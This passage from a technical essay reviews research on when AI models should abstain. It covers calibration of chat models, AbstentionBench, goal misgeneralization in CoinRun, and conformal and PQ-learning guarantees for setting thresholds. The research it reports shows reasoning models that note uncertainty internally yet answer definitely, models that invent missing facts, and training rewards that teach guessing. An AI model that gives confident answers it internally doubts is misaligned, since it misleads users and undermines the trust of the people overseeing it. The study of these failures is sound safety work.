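A confidence score can be useful without being calibrated. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one. Its probabilities are badly off, but a threshold of 0.85 separates right from wrong answers perfectly. Conversely, a model that assigns 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help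 anyone choose which answers to withhold.

The AUROC measures the ranking, here of right answers above wrong ones instead of unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones.

### Token probabilities in 15 chat models

Plaut and colleagues measured both properties in 15 language models fine-tuned for chat, using multiple-choice questions from five public datasets. For each answer they recorded the maximum softmax probability, which here is the probability of the letter the model chose.

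Most of the models were overconfident, giving probabilities above 0.95 even where they were right only 60% of the time. More accurate models were no better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.07), but their confidence was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones (the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.81). Falcon 7B answered 29% of questions correctly and had an AUROC of 0.53, close to chance, while GPT-4o answered 87% correctly and had an AUROC of 0.84.

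The trend has exceptions. Mixtral 8x7B was right more often than the smaller Llama 3.0 8B (69% against 59%), but its AUROC was lower (0.60 against 0.71). The Llama 3.1 models were about as accurate as the 3.0 models but had a much lower calibration error, so accuracy doesn't determine calibration either.

The overconfidence seems to come largely from fine-tuning. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are well calibrated on such questions and become better calibrated as they improve. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports that base models are also well calibrated on open-ended questions if researchers sample answers and group them by meaning. Plaut concludes that fine-tuning distorts the uncertainty information but does not erase it. *Calibration Across Layers* (2025) offers some support for this, since adjusting activations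 along one low-dimensional direction made several open models better calibrated without making them less accurate.

To show that the ranking is useful, Plaut and colleagues let the models abstain. They gave one point for a right answer, none for an abstention and minus two for a wrong answer, and set each model's threshold for abstaining using just 20 labelled questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 2.5 to 27.9 points per 100 questions. GPT-4o's score rose only from 59.9 to 61.4, as it made fewer mistakes before it could abstain.

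That is a good result for 20 labels, but the 20 questions came from the same datasets as the test questions, so the experiment doesn't show that the threshold would hold for a different source. It might not, because *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) found that calibration failures vary with the type of question and are especially pronounced for questions about people. Every question in the experiment also came with a right answer among its options, and users' questions often don't.

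### Questions that have no good answer

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested whether the same confidence scores identify questions a model should not try to answer. Five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters answered ordinary questions and questions with no determinate answer. Confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones, as in the multiple-choice tests. But the models were about as confident on the unanswerable questions as on the ordinary questions they got wrong. Classifiers trained on the confidence scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.54–0.67.

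The models' low accuracy probably explains part of this overlap. They got only 28–42% of the answerable questions right, so most of their answers to these questions were wrong, and the wrong answers had low confidence too. A more accurate model might show a larger gap.

That explanation doesn't account for the results of Wagner's other main test, which used real questions from Reddit, half of them based on a false assumption. A parent might ask the health assistant, for example, which antibiotic clears up a cold fastest. Raw confidence separated sound questions from those with false assumptions with an AUROC of only 0.49–0.58, so the models answered both with nearly the same confidence. Asking the models directly whether a question made a false assumption gave an AUROC of at most 0.67.

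On the Reddit questions, probes did better than the models' confidence, scoring 0.69–0.78, while a classifier that saw only the words of the question scored 0.59. The probes had scored 0.97–0.99 on the first set of questions, but the same kind of classifier scored 0.87 on that set, so much of the answer could be guessed from the topic. The models' activations therefore contain some information about false assumptions that their confidence lacks, though much less than the first test suggested.

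Wagner also told Llama 3.1 8B to point out false assumptions instead of answering. It challenged 74% of the questions with false assumptions but also 57% of the sound ones, in one case by denying that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. When a probe decided which questions got this instruction, the model challenged only 42% of the questions with false assumptions and 14% of the sound ones. The probe raised the share of challenges that were warranted from 56% to 75%.

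### AbstentionBench

A model may have useful information about its uncertainty and still give a definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline to answer, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. These questions may have no known answer, make a false assumption, depend on personal opinion or on events after the model's training, leave out a necessary fact, or be unclear about what the user wants. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight.

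A response counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem, so the models did not have to refuse outright. A language model judged the responses and was right in 88% of the cases that people checked.

Models almost always abstained on one set of questions to which nobody knows the answer, but almost never on MediQ, a set of medical questions that leave out details about the patient. Among Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters, size had almost no effect on average performance.

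Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. When the researchers removed necessary information from standard problems, the reasoning models often made it up. The models' written reasoning contained more expressions of uncertainty than their final answers, which were often definite despite that uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain.

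A likely cause is the way developers reward answers. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than abstaining. Training on such rewards teaches a model to guess. *Abstain-R1* (2026) therefore uses reinforcement learning to train models to abstain and explain what is missing. It notes that earlier work of this kind made the remaining answers more accurate but lowered the total number of right ones. Describing in the system prompt when the model should abstain requires no further training, and it helped both kinds of model in the tests by Kirichenko and colleagues.

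The models in AbstentionBench date from early 2025 or before, so its overall scores are out of date. The effect of reasoning may also depend on the setting. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) found that prompting models to reason step by step improved their decisions about when to abstain in eight of ten cases. This improvement came from an instruction rather than a change in training, which may explain the difference.

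### Measurements from August 2026

Şenol and colleagues ran their 14 models on 3,000 questions in August 2026. A quarter of the questions were about invented people, places or works, a quarter were about events after the model's training, and a quarter asked for real but obscure facts. The rest came with a document in which a redaction marker replaced the answer. The table below shows five of the models. The last column is one minus the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, counting only answers given without a hedge, so 1 is perfect.

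| Model | Abstained or hedged | Unhedged false answers | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 73.7% | 16.0% | 0.86 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 85.9% | 11.2% | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57.4% | 32.3% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.0% | 63.1% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.5% | 65.3% | 0.30 |

Newer models were not consistently more cautious. Claude 5 Sonnet gave unhedged false answers more often than the much older Claude 3 Haiku, but it also gave more correct answers, and its stated confidence was far more accurate. GPT-5.4-mini gave false answers to nearly two thirds of the questions. Gemma 4 31B, another recent model, had the worst calibration of the 14 models.

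The automatic scoring somewhat exaggerated the differences between models, spreading them further apart than human coders did. The 14 models also ran with reasoning turned off and did not include the strongest ones available at the end of 2026. Every question was one that the model could not, or probably could not, answer, so a model that always declined would also have had a perfect record of restraint. Şenol and colleagues checked for this by putting the missing information back into the documents, and nearly all the models then found it.

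Models did best on the redacted documents, which seems to contradict AbstentionBench, where missing information was among the hardest problems. The difference is probably due to the redaction marker, which shows the model exactly where something is missing. When a patient forgets to mention kidney disease, nothing in the message indicates the omission. Obscure facts were the hardest category. Scores varied most on invented names, from 0.11 to 0.93 on the combined measure of restraint and calibration.

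A model's performance on one kind of question was also a poor predictor of its performance on some others. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on invented names but eleventh on redacted documents, while Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth on invented names and first on redacted documents. A developer who tested a model on only one of these could badly misjudge how it would handle the other.

### The moved coin

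Language models have at least some familiarity with questions that have no answer, but an agent trained to play CoinRun, a simple video game, had no reason in its training to doubt its goal. The agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin, which in training is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced a test in which the coin is somewhere else. The agent skilfully avoids the obstacles, ignores the coin and runs to the wall. Like the coffee robot's training, the agent's training was consistent with two goals, and the agent learned the wrong one.

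In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent ask a mentor for help. The mentor was a second agent, trained on levels with moved coins, which chose the action whenever the first agent asked. They tested five rules for when to ask based on the agent's action probabilities, such as asking when the highest probability was low. They also tested Deep-SVDD, which learns to map familiar observations close to a single point and treats distance from that point as a sign of unfamiliarity.

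Every method did better than having no help. But for the same number of help requests, the five methods based on action probabilities did clearly worse than asking at random, and the better version of Deep-SVDD did about as well as random. The agent rarely asked for help when it met the coin, the one thing that had changed. It asked most often at the wall, after it had passed the coin.

To find out whether a better strategy existed, Trinh and colleagues trained separate policies to decide when to ask, using the test levels themselves, which would be impossible in a real deployment. These policies did far better than every other method. One, given the screen as input, asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. Another, given only the first agent's internal features, asked less often when the coin was visible than when it was not, and mostly asked near ledges,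 where coins often happened to be. Trinh and colleagues infer that the first agent's features do not represent the coin at all. If so, no estimate based on those features could have detected that the coin had moved, much as the classifier in the test by Li and colleagues could not tell dogs from cats.

In a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), which Plaut summarises, the mentor stayed in control for the rest of the level after the first request for help. Two simple rules did best, requesting help when the highest action probability was low and requesting it with a fixed probability at every step. An ensemble and Deep-SVDD did no better than requesting help at the start of randomly chosen levels.

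The low-probability rule may have improved because the mentor can now take over at the wall and go back for the coin, even if the request comes late. Plaut points out that the fixed-probability rule works only because running to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. If pursuing the wrong goal killed the agent, help would come too late. The ensemble may have failed because every network had learned to run right, which left no disagreement to detect.

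Experience with the new levels can help even without a reward. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning on levels of the game CoinRun where the coin had been moved, but never received any reward there. It got the coin 71.7% of the time, about 16 percentage points above the baseline. The standard agent beat the same baseline by less than four points.

### When unfamiliar cases make a model uncertain

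A model's confidence seems to fall when it has difficulty producing an answer, for instance because several answers are plausible. Unfamiliar cases often cause this difficulty, but not always. Moving the coin did not make it harder for the agent to run to the wall, and a false assumption does not make it harder for a model to write a fluent reply.

Models tend to become more uncertain when evidence conflicts, but not uncertain enough. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, every model abstained more often as its sources became more contradictory. In the most contradictory cases, however, no model abstained more than 82% of the time, while people abstained about 98% of the time. Models can also abstain in the wrong cases. *TRAPSBench* (2026) describes Gemini 2.5 Pro declining to name the colour on top of a tumbling die when the video showed it, and confidently answering "blue" when the video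 did not.

Ordinary new situations can also raise uncertainty. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), agents trained on a few CoinRun levels played new levels with the same goal, and disagreement within an ensemble helped predict when an agent was about to fail. An unfamiliar jump makes a level harder to play, whereas putting the coin in an unfamiliar place does not if the agent ignores coins.

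The evidence is mixed for unfamiliar names. When Wagner asked a small model about invented countries and well-known real ones, the model's confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90. But in other tests about capitals, languages and currencies, where only the name in the question varied, output uncertainty was close to chance at identifying what the model did not know. Results on invented names also varied widely among the models of August 2026, which suggests that how well uncertainty marks unfamiliar names depends heavily on the model.

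A model's uncertainty is least reliable when the model can easily give a wrong answer, for example by accepting a false assumption, filling in a missing detail or repeating an outdated fact. Better models may do worse with outdated facts. In tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, models that correctly answered more of the questions whose answers were still valid were less likely to abstain when the answer had changed since their training.

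Contradictory symptoms would probably lower the health assistant's confidence, and a threshold could then pass the case to a clinician. A patient who asks about ibuprofen without mentioning a kidney disease would probably get a confident answer that is right for most people but dangerous for that patient. Low uncertainty is therefore weak evidence that a question lies inside the verified region, though high uncertainty is still a good reason to stop the assistant. A fixed rule to ask about other illnesses before recommending a painkiller would help the patient with kidney disease more than any confidence threshold.

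## Setting the threshold for abstaining

Developers must choose a threshold for whatever score the system uses. If the score is an accurate probability, the threshold follows from how harmful errors are compared with abstentions. Otherwise, developers can set it with a calibration set, which is a set of checked cases held back from training. Some ways of doing this come with a mathematical guarantee.

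### Chow's rule

Suppose that handing a question to a clinician has a loss of 1 and a wrong answer has a loss of 20. If the assistant's answer is right with probability p, the expected loss from answering is 20(1 − p), which is less than 1 only when p is above 0.95. This is an application of Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow analysed in 1970, of abstaining whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. In general, if an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of c, the system should answer only when p > 1 − c.

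The cost of abstaining can differ between inputs, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a separate cost c(x) for each input x. For the health assistant, a delay harms someone with chest pain far more than someone with a cold. The system doesn't need to know p exactly. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when c is 0.2, the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8.

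Some tests of language models now state the penalty for a wrong answer in advance, so a model can apply the same rule. In the version that *Answer or Abstain* (2026) analyses, a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence level. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only when p > t. The penalty is three points for t = 0.75 and nine for t = 0.9. The two-point penalty that Plaut and colleagues used in their abstention experiment corresponds to t = 2/3.

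However, Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities, at least near the threshold. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule did poorly when the probability estimates were significantly wrong. Most of the chat models that Plaut and colleagues tested were too overconfident for their probabilities to be used this way.

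### The curve of error against answer rate

Developers can instead measure the effect of each threshold. They rank the calibration questions from most to least confident, let the system answer only the top k, and plot the selective error against the answer rate as k grows. The curve ends at the base error, the error rate when the system answers everything. If the confidence score is useful, the selective error is lower at lower answer rates. The curve is roughly flat when the score carries no information, so abstaining doesn't make the remaining answers more reliable.

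Abstaining has diminishing returns if the score ranks cases well. The first 100 questions the system declines to answer might each have a 40% chance of a wrong answer, so abstaining prevents about 40 errors. Later questions might have only a 2% chance of error, so another 100 abstentions would prevent about two. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes Chow's exact version of this result: under the best rule, the rate at which total errors fall as abstentions increase equals the error probability at the threshold.

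If a developer picks the threshold with the highest answer rate at which the measured error is acceptable, that threshold tends to look good partly by luck, because the error is measured on a finite sample and the search covers many thresholds. Conformal methods correct for this.

### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s. In the split version, developers give each calibration case a score for how badly the right answer fits the model's output, such as one minus the probability the model gave to that answer. They sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the cutoff, where α is the error rate they will tolerate. For a new question, the system returns every answer whose score is at or below the cutoff.

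The method assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. With n = 1,000 and α = 5%, the cutoff is the 951st smallest calibration score, so the probability that the returned set contains the right answer is at least 951/1,001, just over 95%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, though the sets may then be very large.

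A clinician might find a set of possible diagnoses useful, but the health assistant has to give one answer or hand the case over. Developers also can't score every possible wording of the right answer in free text.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from sets that miss the right answer to other kinds of loss, including wrong answers from a system that may abstain. Let λ be the confidence that the assistant needs before it answers, so that a larger λ is stricter. The procedure has four steps:

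1. Run the assistant on n calibration questions and have clinicians mark each answer as right or wrong. Any mistakes they make will carry over into the guarantee.
2. For each question i and threshold λ, set the loss L_i(λ) to 1 if the assistant would answer and be wrong, and to 0 otherwise. The largest possible loss, B, is therefore 1.
3. Pick the most permissive threshold for which (L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.
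4. Use that threshold for new questions. If no threshold meets the condition, always abstain.

With n = 1,000, B = 1 and α = 5%, the condition is (errors + 1)/1,001 ≤ 0.05, so the assistant may answer at most 49 of the calibration questions wrongly. With fewer than 19 calibration questions, even zero errors would not meet the condition.

If the questions are exchangeable, the chance that the assistant answers the next question and gets it wrong is then at most 5%. Suppose we also knew the loss on the next question, and let λ* be the most permissive threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 questions is at most α. The next question is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at λ* is at most α. Since we don't know its loss, the procedure uses the largest possible loss, B, instead, and so picks a threshold at least as strict as λ*. If a stricter threshold never increases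 the loss, the expected loss at the chosen threshold is also at most α.

Adding B makes the method only slightly more conservative. Under mild extra conditions, the expected loss is at most 2B/(n + 1) below α, which is about 0.2 percentage points in the example.

The last step of the proof requires that the loss not rise as the threshold tightens. Without this condition, a stricter threshold could give a higher loss on the next question, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. One remedy is to replace each loss with the largest value it takes at any stricter threshold, but this makes the system far too cautious unless the loss was already nearly monotone.

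The parameter λ can also be something other than an abstention threshold. Conformal policy control, for example, uses a similar calculation to limit how far a new policy may depart from a trusted one.

### Wrong answers per question and per answer

Conformal risk control, as applied above, limits the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, which is the answer rate multiplied by the selective error (the share of given answers that are wrong). If the assistant answers 980 of the 1,000 calibration questions and gets 49 wrong, its selective error is 5%. If it answers only 490 and gets 49 wrong, its selective error is 10%, but the guarantee is the same because 4.9% of all questions get a wrong answer in both cases. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that an abstention counts as zero loss for models that translate questions into database queries.

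Limiting the total number of bad answers may be enough for a hospital, but a patient who has received an answer needs to know the selective error, which is how often the model is wrong when it answers. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, based on the fact that anyone can see whether the model answered.

The original procedure can't control the selective error directly, because this rate can rise as the threshold gets stricter. If 5 of 100 answers are wrong and a stricter threshold removes 20 correct ones, the selective error rises from 5% to 6.25%.

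### Controlling the selective error

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) rewrites the loss so that a right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer 1, and an abstention α. Because each abstention contributes exactly α, the average loss over all questions is at most α only if the average over the answered questions is too. This loss isn't monotone either, since tightening the threshold can make the model abstain on a question it would have answered correctly, which raises the loss on that question from 0 to α.

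Angelopoulos therefore replaces monotonicity with stability, which measures how much the loss changes when one case is left out of the calibration set. The choice of threshold tends to be stable when the score ranks cases reasonably well. In a test on ImageNet photographs with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimated correction was only 0.006, and applying it raised accuracy from just below the target to slightly above it. The estimate comes from resampling the calibration data, and Angelopoulos has not proved that it is reliable in general. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a fixed list of thresholds if the calibration set is large relative to the list.

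Another approach uses confidence bounds. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) start with K candidate thresholds fixed in advance. For each one, they count the answers and errors in the calibration set and compute an upper bound on the selective error that fails with probability at most δ/K. They then choose the most permissive threshold whose bound is at most α, if there is one. The probability that any of the K bounds fails is at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, any threshold they choose has a selective error of at most α.

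Conformal risk control limits the average loss over the calibration sets that developers might have drawn, while a confidence bound limits how often they draw one that leads to a bad threshold. The confidence bound is usually more cautious, as it was in the ImageNet test.

Xu and colleagues instead fix the answer rate by applying the conformal cutoff to the model's uncertainty, then use Bayes' rule to estimate the accuracy of the answers. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions, and the threshold keeps 70% of all its answers and 90% of its right ones. The accuracy of the kept answers is then 0.9 × 0.6 / 0.7, or about 77%. They also adjust the model's confidence using changes in its internal representations, and report an average accuracy of 75.0% on answered questions across six datasets. Their formula uses the accuracy measured on the calibration set in place of the true accuracy, so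 I would treat its result as a good estimate rather than a strict bound.

### The least abstention a perfect score needs

No choice of threshold can avoid abstaining if the model makes too many mistakes. Let μ be the base error and a the share of questions on which the system abstains. A perfect score would spend every abstention on an error, leaving errors on a share μ − a of all questions and answers on a share 1 − a. To meet the target we need

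(μ − a) / (1 − a) ≤ α,

which rearranges to

a ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

If the model gets μ = 20% of questions wrong and the target error rate among answered questions is α = 5%, the system must abstain on at least 0.15/0.95, or about 16%, of questions. Out of 1,000 questions with 200 wrong answers, a system with a perfect score would withhold 158 of the wrong ones, leaving 42 errors in 842 answers. With any real score, the system also withholds some right answers, so it has to abstain more. If the target were instead the share of all questions answered wrongly, a system with a perfect score would need to abstain on only μ − α, or 15%.

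Liu and colleagues attribute the bound to Kotte's *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026). Kotte derives it but calls the algebra elementary and this form of the result standard, so the bound is probably much older. Kotte credits Chow and later researchers with the related theory of which cases a system should reject.

Kotte refines the bound for cases where no single error can have a loss of more than M, where M is below 1. The minimum abstention rate is then (μ − α)/(M − α). If M is 0.5, the same μ and α require abstention on at least 0.15/0.45, or 33%, of questions. The minimum is higher because the same average loss must come from more questions, so each abstention removes less of it.

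Dong and Shinnou's experiments show how far a real score is from the minimum. They used semantic entropy, computed from ten samples per question, on seven open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and repeated each test over 100 random splits into calibration and test halves. The table gives results for six of the models on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, with a target selective error of 5%. The third column gives the bound calculated from each model's base error, and the next two give averages over the splits that produced a threshold.

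| Model | Base error | Least possible abstention | Actual abstention | Selective error | Splits with no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.8% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 4.4% | 0 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 18.2% | 13.9% | 34.5% | 4.3% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.2% | 17.1% | 42.8% | 4.3% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 23.3% | 60.9% | 4.1% | 0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 34.7% | 31.3% | 95.9% | 5.5% | 86 |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.0% | 37.9% | – | – | 100 |

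The first four models met the target but abstained about two and a half times as often as a perfect score would have required. Relaxing the target to 10% let Qwen2.5 14B answer 86.5% of the questions instead of 66.1%. The theorem doesn't strictly cover these experiments because they used δ rather than δ/K for each bound, on the grounds that the selective error is nearly monotone.

Kotte ran a broader study of tasks such as extracting names from text, answering factual questions and classifying inputs. It covered six open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, eight datasets and six scores. The best of three methods certified a threshold in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets of 5–20%. All 80 met their targets on the test data.

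High base errors explain much of this. To meet a 10% error target, the models would have had to abstain on an average of 40% of the extraction tasks and 58% of the factual questions, even with a score that ranked their answers perfectly. Combining several scores improved the ranking slightly but never produced a certified threshold where every individual score had failed. The bound applies to any model, but these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one would have a lower base error and need fewer abstentions.

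### Small calibration sets

Clinicians' time is expensive, so a developer may have only a hundred or so checked answers. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) studied similarly small calibration sets, using seven open models of up to 8 billion parameters that solved school mathematics problems. Each model had between 67 and 158 calibration problems.

The arithmetic is the same as for the clinicians' 3,000 error-free checks. If the assistant answers m calibration questions without an error, the upper bound on its selective error is 1 − δ^(1/m). With a single threshold fixed in advance, certifying a selective error of 5% with δ = 10% takes 45 answers without an error. Choosing among 20 thresholds means dividing δ by 20, which raises the number to 104. Four of Balaji's seven models have calibration sets smaller than that. Each error among the answers raises the required number further.

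Balaji therefore set an easier target, three quarters of each model's base error. For 15 of 21 combinations of model and score, the standard method still found a threshold in at most 10% of random calibration sets. The average answer rate, counting sets with no threshold as zero, was 5%.

A revised method raised it to 16%. It fixes the thresholds using separate training data, starts with one that lets through enough answers for a certificate, and tests looser ones in turn until a test fails. Because the order is fixed in advance, each test can use the full δ.

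Small calibration sets also expose a weakness in the guarantee. The guarantee requires only that a method return a bad threshold for at most a share δ of calibration sets, and sets for which it returns no threshold count as successes. If δ is 10% and the method returns a threshold for only 10% of the sets, every threshold it returns could be bad. In Balaji's simulations, the standard method returned a bad threshold for at most 0.3% of all calibration sets, but in one setting 69% of the thresholds it did return were bad.

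Most of these thresholds missed the target slightly, typically by 4–12% of its value. The same effect may explain the Vicuna 13B row, where the 14 splits that produced a threshold had an average selective error above the target. A developer should therefore report how often the method finds a threshold as well as the error rate it certifies.

### Averages, exchangeability and poor scores

These guarantees are averages over cases, so the assistant can meet its target and still fail on every question about one rare drug. A separate threshold for that drug would protect patients who take it, but setting it would require calibration questions about that drug.

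The guarantee of conformal risk control is also an average over calibration sets, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit, but a hospital has only one calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a system that marks tumours in images, using 1,000 calibration images and a target of missing 10% of the tumour area. Over 1,000 random splits, the system missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded the target.

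Exchangeability fails when the questions change. Balaji applied thresholds set on the school mathematics problems to other reasoning tests, with each model's original base error as the target. The error among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of 45 cases where the new test was harder than the original, and in none of 27 where it was easier. The error among accepted answers was typically 94% of the base error on the new test, so abstaining barely reduced it. In Kotte's study, thresholds moved to another dataset missed the target in 14 of 16 runs. Arbitrary shifts like these need different methods.

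Developers can also break exchangeability by using the score to choose among answers. Balaji had models write up to 32 solutions to each problem and kept the highest-scoring one. For one model and score, the error among accepted solutions rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target. Calibrating on solutions selected the same way restores the guarantee, but in three of the four main cases the answer rate then fell to 0.5% or less.

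The guarantee holds even with a poor score, but the system has to abstain more often. Balaji's simulations used a base error of 16% and a target of 12%. With a score that had an AUROC of 0.76, the system needed about 500 calibration problems before it could answer half of the questions. With an AUROC of 0.66, even 3,000 were not enough. With the small calibration sets in the real tests, the answer rate depended more on the score's quality than on the model's accuracy, but Balaji had set each model's target relative to its own base error. When the target is fixed, as it would be for the health assistant, a more accurate model also helps directly, because there are fewer errors to remove.

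## Guarantees when deployment inputs can come from anywhere

Conformal guarantees require the calibration questions and the new ones to be exchangeable. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee without that requirement, which holds even if an attacker picks the deployment inputs. However, the method needs a sample of those inputs, and it doesn't guarantee that the system will answer many of them.

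### PQ learning

Let P be the distribution of the checked cases and Q the distribution of inputs in deployment. An unknown function f gives the correct label, 0 or 1, for every input. The learner gets labeled cases from P and unlabeled inputs from Q. For the health assistant, f(x) could be the clinicians' verdict on the assistant's answer to question x, so predicting f well would show which answers are fit to send.

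The learner outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs, and it rejects everything outside S. In PQ learning, two quantities must both be at most some small ε, with high probability:

- The error on Q is the probability that an input from Q lies in S and h labels it wrongly.
- The rejection rate on P is the probability that an input from P lies outside S.

The definition has to limit rejections, because a learner that rejects everything makes no errors. It limits them on P because it can't do so on Q, which may have nothing in common with P. If the clinicians checked only questions about adults and every deployment question is about a newborn, the learner may have to reject them all. But the rejection rate on Q is at most the rejection rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of inputs. If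 30% of deployment questions are of a kind that P lacks and the rest come from P, the distance is 0.3, so the learner rejects at most 30% + ε of deployment questions.

As in conformal risk control, the error on Q is a share of all inputs, not just of those the system answers.

The unlabelled inputs from Q matter because an attacker who finds one mistake can repeat it. Each copy may look familiar, so a rejection rule fixed in advance lets them all through. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, they found an image that a classifier got wrong and added 3,000 copies, each with one pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, a network that uses only labelled data to learn when to abstain, had an error rate of 0.8% when the unfamiliar images were capital letters and 76.8% when they were these copies. A simple method that learned to tell the test images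 from the training images kept errors low in both tests while rejecting few ordinary letters.

### Rejectron

Their main algorithm, Rejectron, starts with a known class C of functions that is assumed to contain f. It has four steps:

1. Find a classifier h in C that matches all n labelled cases.
2. Search C for a rival that agrees with h on every labelled case but disagrees with it on as many as possible of the deployment inputs not yet rejected.
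3. If the best rival disagrees on at most a share ε of the deployment inputs, stop.
4. Otherwise, reject every input on which the rival and h disagree, including any that arrive later, and return to step 2.

Each round rejects more than a share ε of the deployment sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

This limits errors because f is one of the possible rivals. It agrees with h on the labelled cases, so if h were wrong on more than a share ε of the inputs still accepted, the search would have found a rival and continued. The algorithm doesn't need to identify which rival is f. It also never rejects a labelled case, so it is unlikely to reject many new cases from P.

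The theorem uses the VC dimension of C, written d, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in C can label in every possible way. Given n labelled cases from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q, the error on Q is at most 2ε* and the rejection rate on P is at most ε*, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

P and Q can be any distributions. But C must contain f, f must be the same for both distributions, and the algorithm must be able to find the best-fitting function in C for any labelled dataset.

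A tight bound needs a lot of data. With d = 1, the 3,000 checked cases and δ = 5%, ε* is about 17%, so the theorem allows an error of 34%. Lowering ε* to 1% takes about 1.2 million cases from each distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some classes, no learner's error can shrink fundamentally faster than √(d/n), whereas without a shift the error shrinks roughly as d/n.

Imperfect labels raise the error further. If the best function in C is wrong on 1% of cases from both distributions, no learner can guarantee that the error on Q and the rejection rate on P are both below about 3.5%.

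### A blood test with one threshold

Suppose f indicates whether a blood level x needs urgent care, and C contains every rule of the form "urgent below θ, fine at or above θ". The clinicians label 3,000 levels drawn uniformly from [0, 1] (the distribution P), while the levels in deployment are drawn uniformly from [0, 2] (the distribution Q). The total variation distance between P and Q is one half, because half of Q lies above 1, where P has no cases.

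Suppose the clinicians label every level urgent. The highest level they labelled will be just under 1, and θ could be anywhere above it. If h uses θ = 1.5, a rival with θ just above the highest labelled level disagrees with h from there up to 1.5, so Rejectron rejects those levels, which are about a quarter of the deployment levels. Another rival, which calls every level urgent, disagrees with h from 1.5 to 2, so Rejectron rejects those levels too. It then answers "urgent" up to about 1 and rejects the rest, so it makes no errors wherever θ is. Among new levels from P, it rejects only those above the highest labelled one, on average one in 3,001. This is far below the theorem's 17%, which has to cover the worst case.

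Suppose the clinicians judge the checked levels urgent below 0.6 and fine otherwise. Every rule in C that fits these labels has θ very close to 0.6, so no rival disagrees with h about levels above 1. Rejectron answers "fine" for all levels above 1, although nobody checked any of them. These answers are correct if f has the assumed form. But both low and high potassium are dangerous, so in a potassium test Rejectron would wrongly answer "fine" for patients with the highest levels. If C had also contained rules with an upper limit, Rejectron would have found a rival and rejected the levels above 1.

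### Accepting or rejecting a whole deployment

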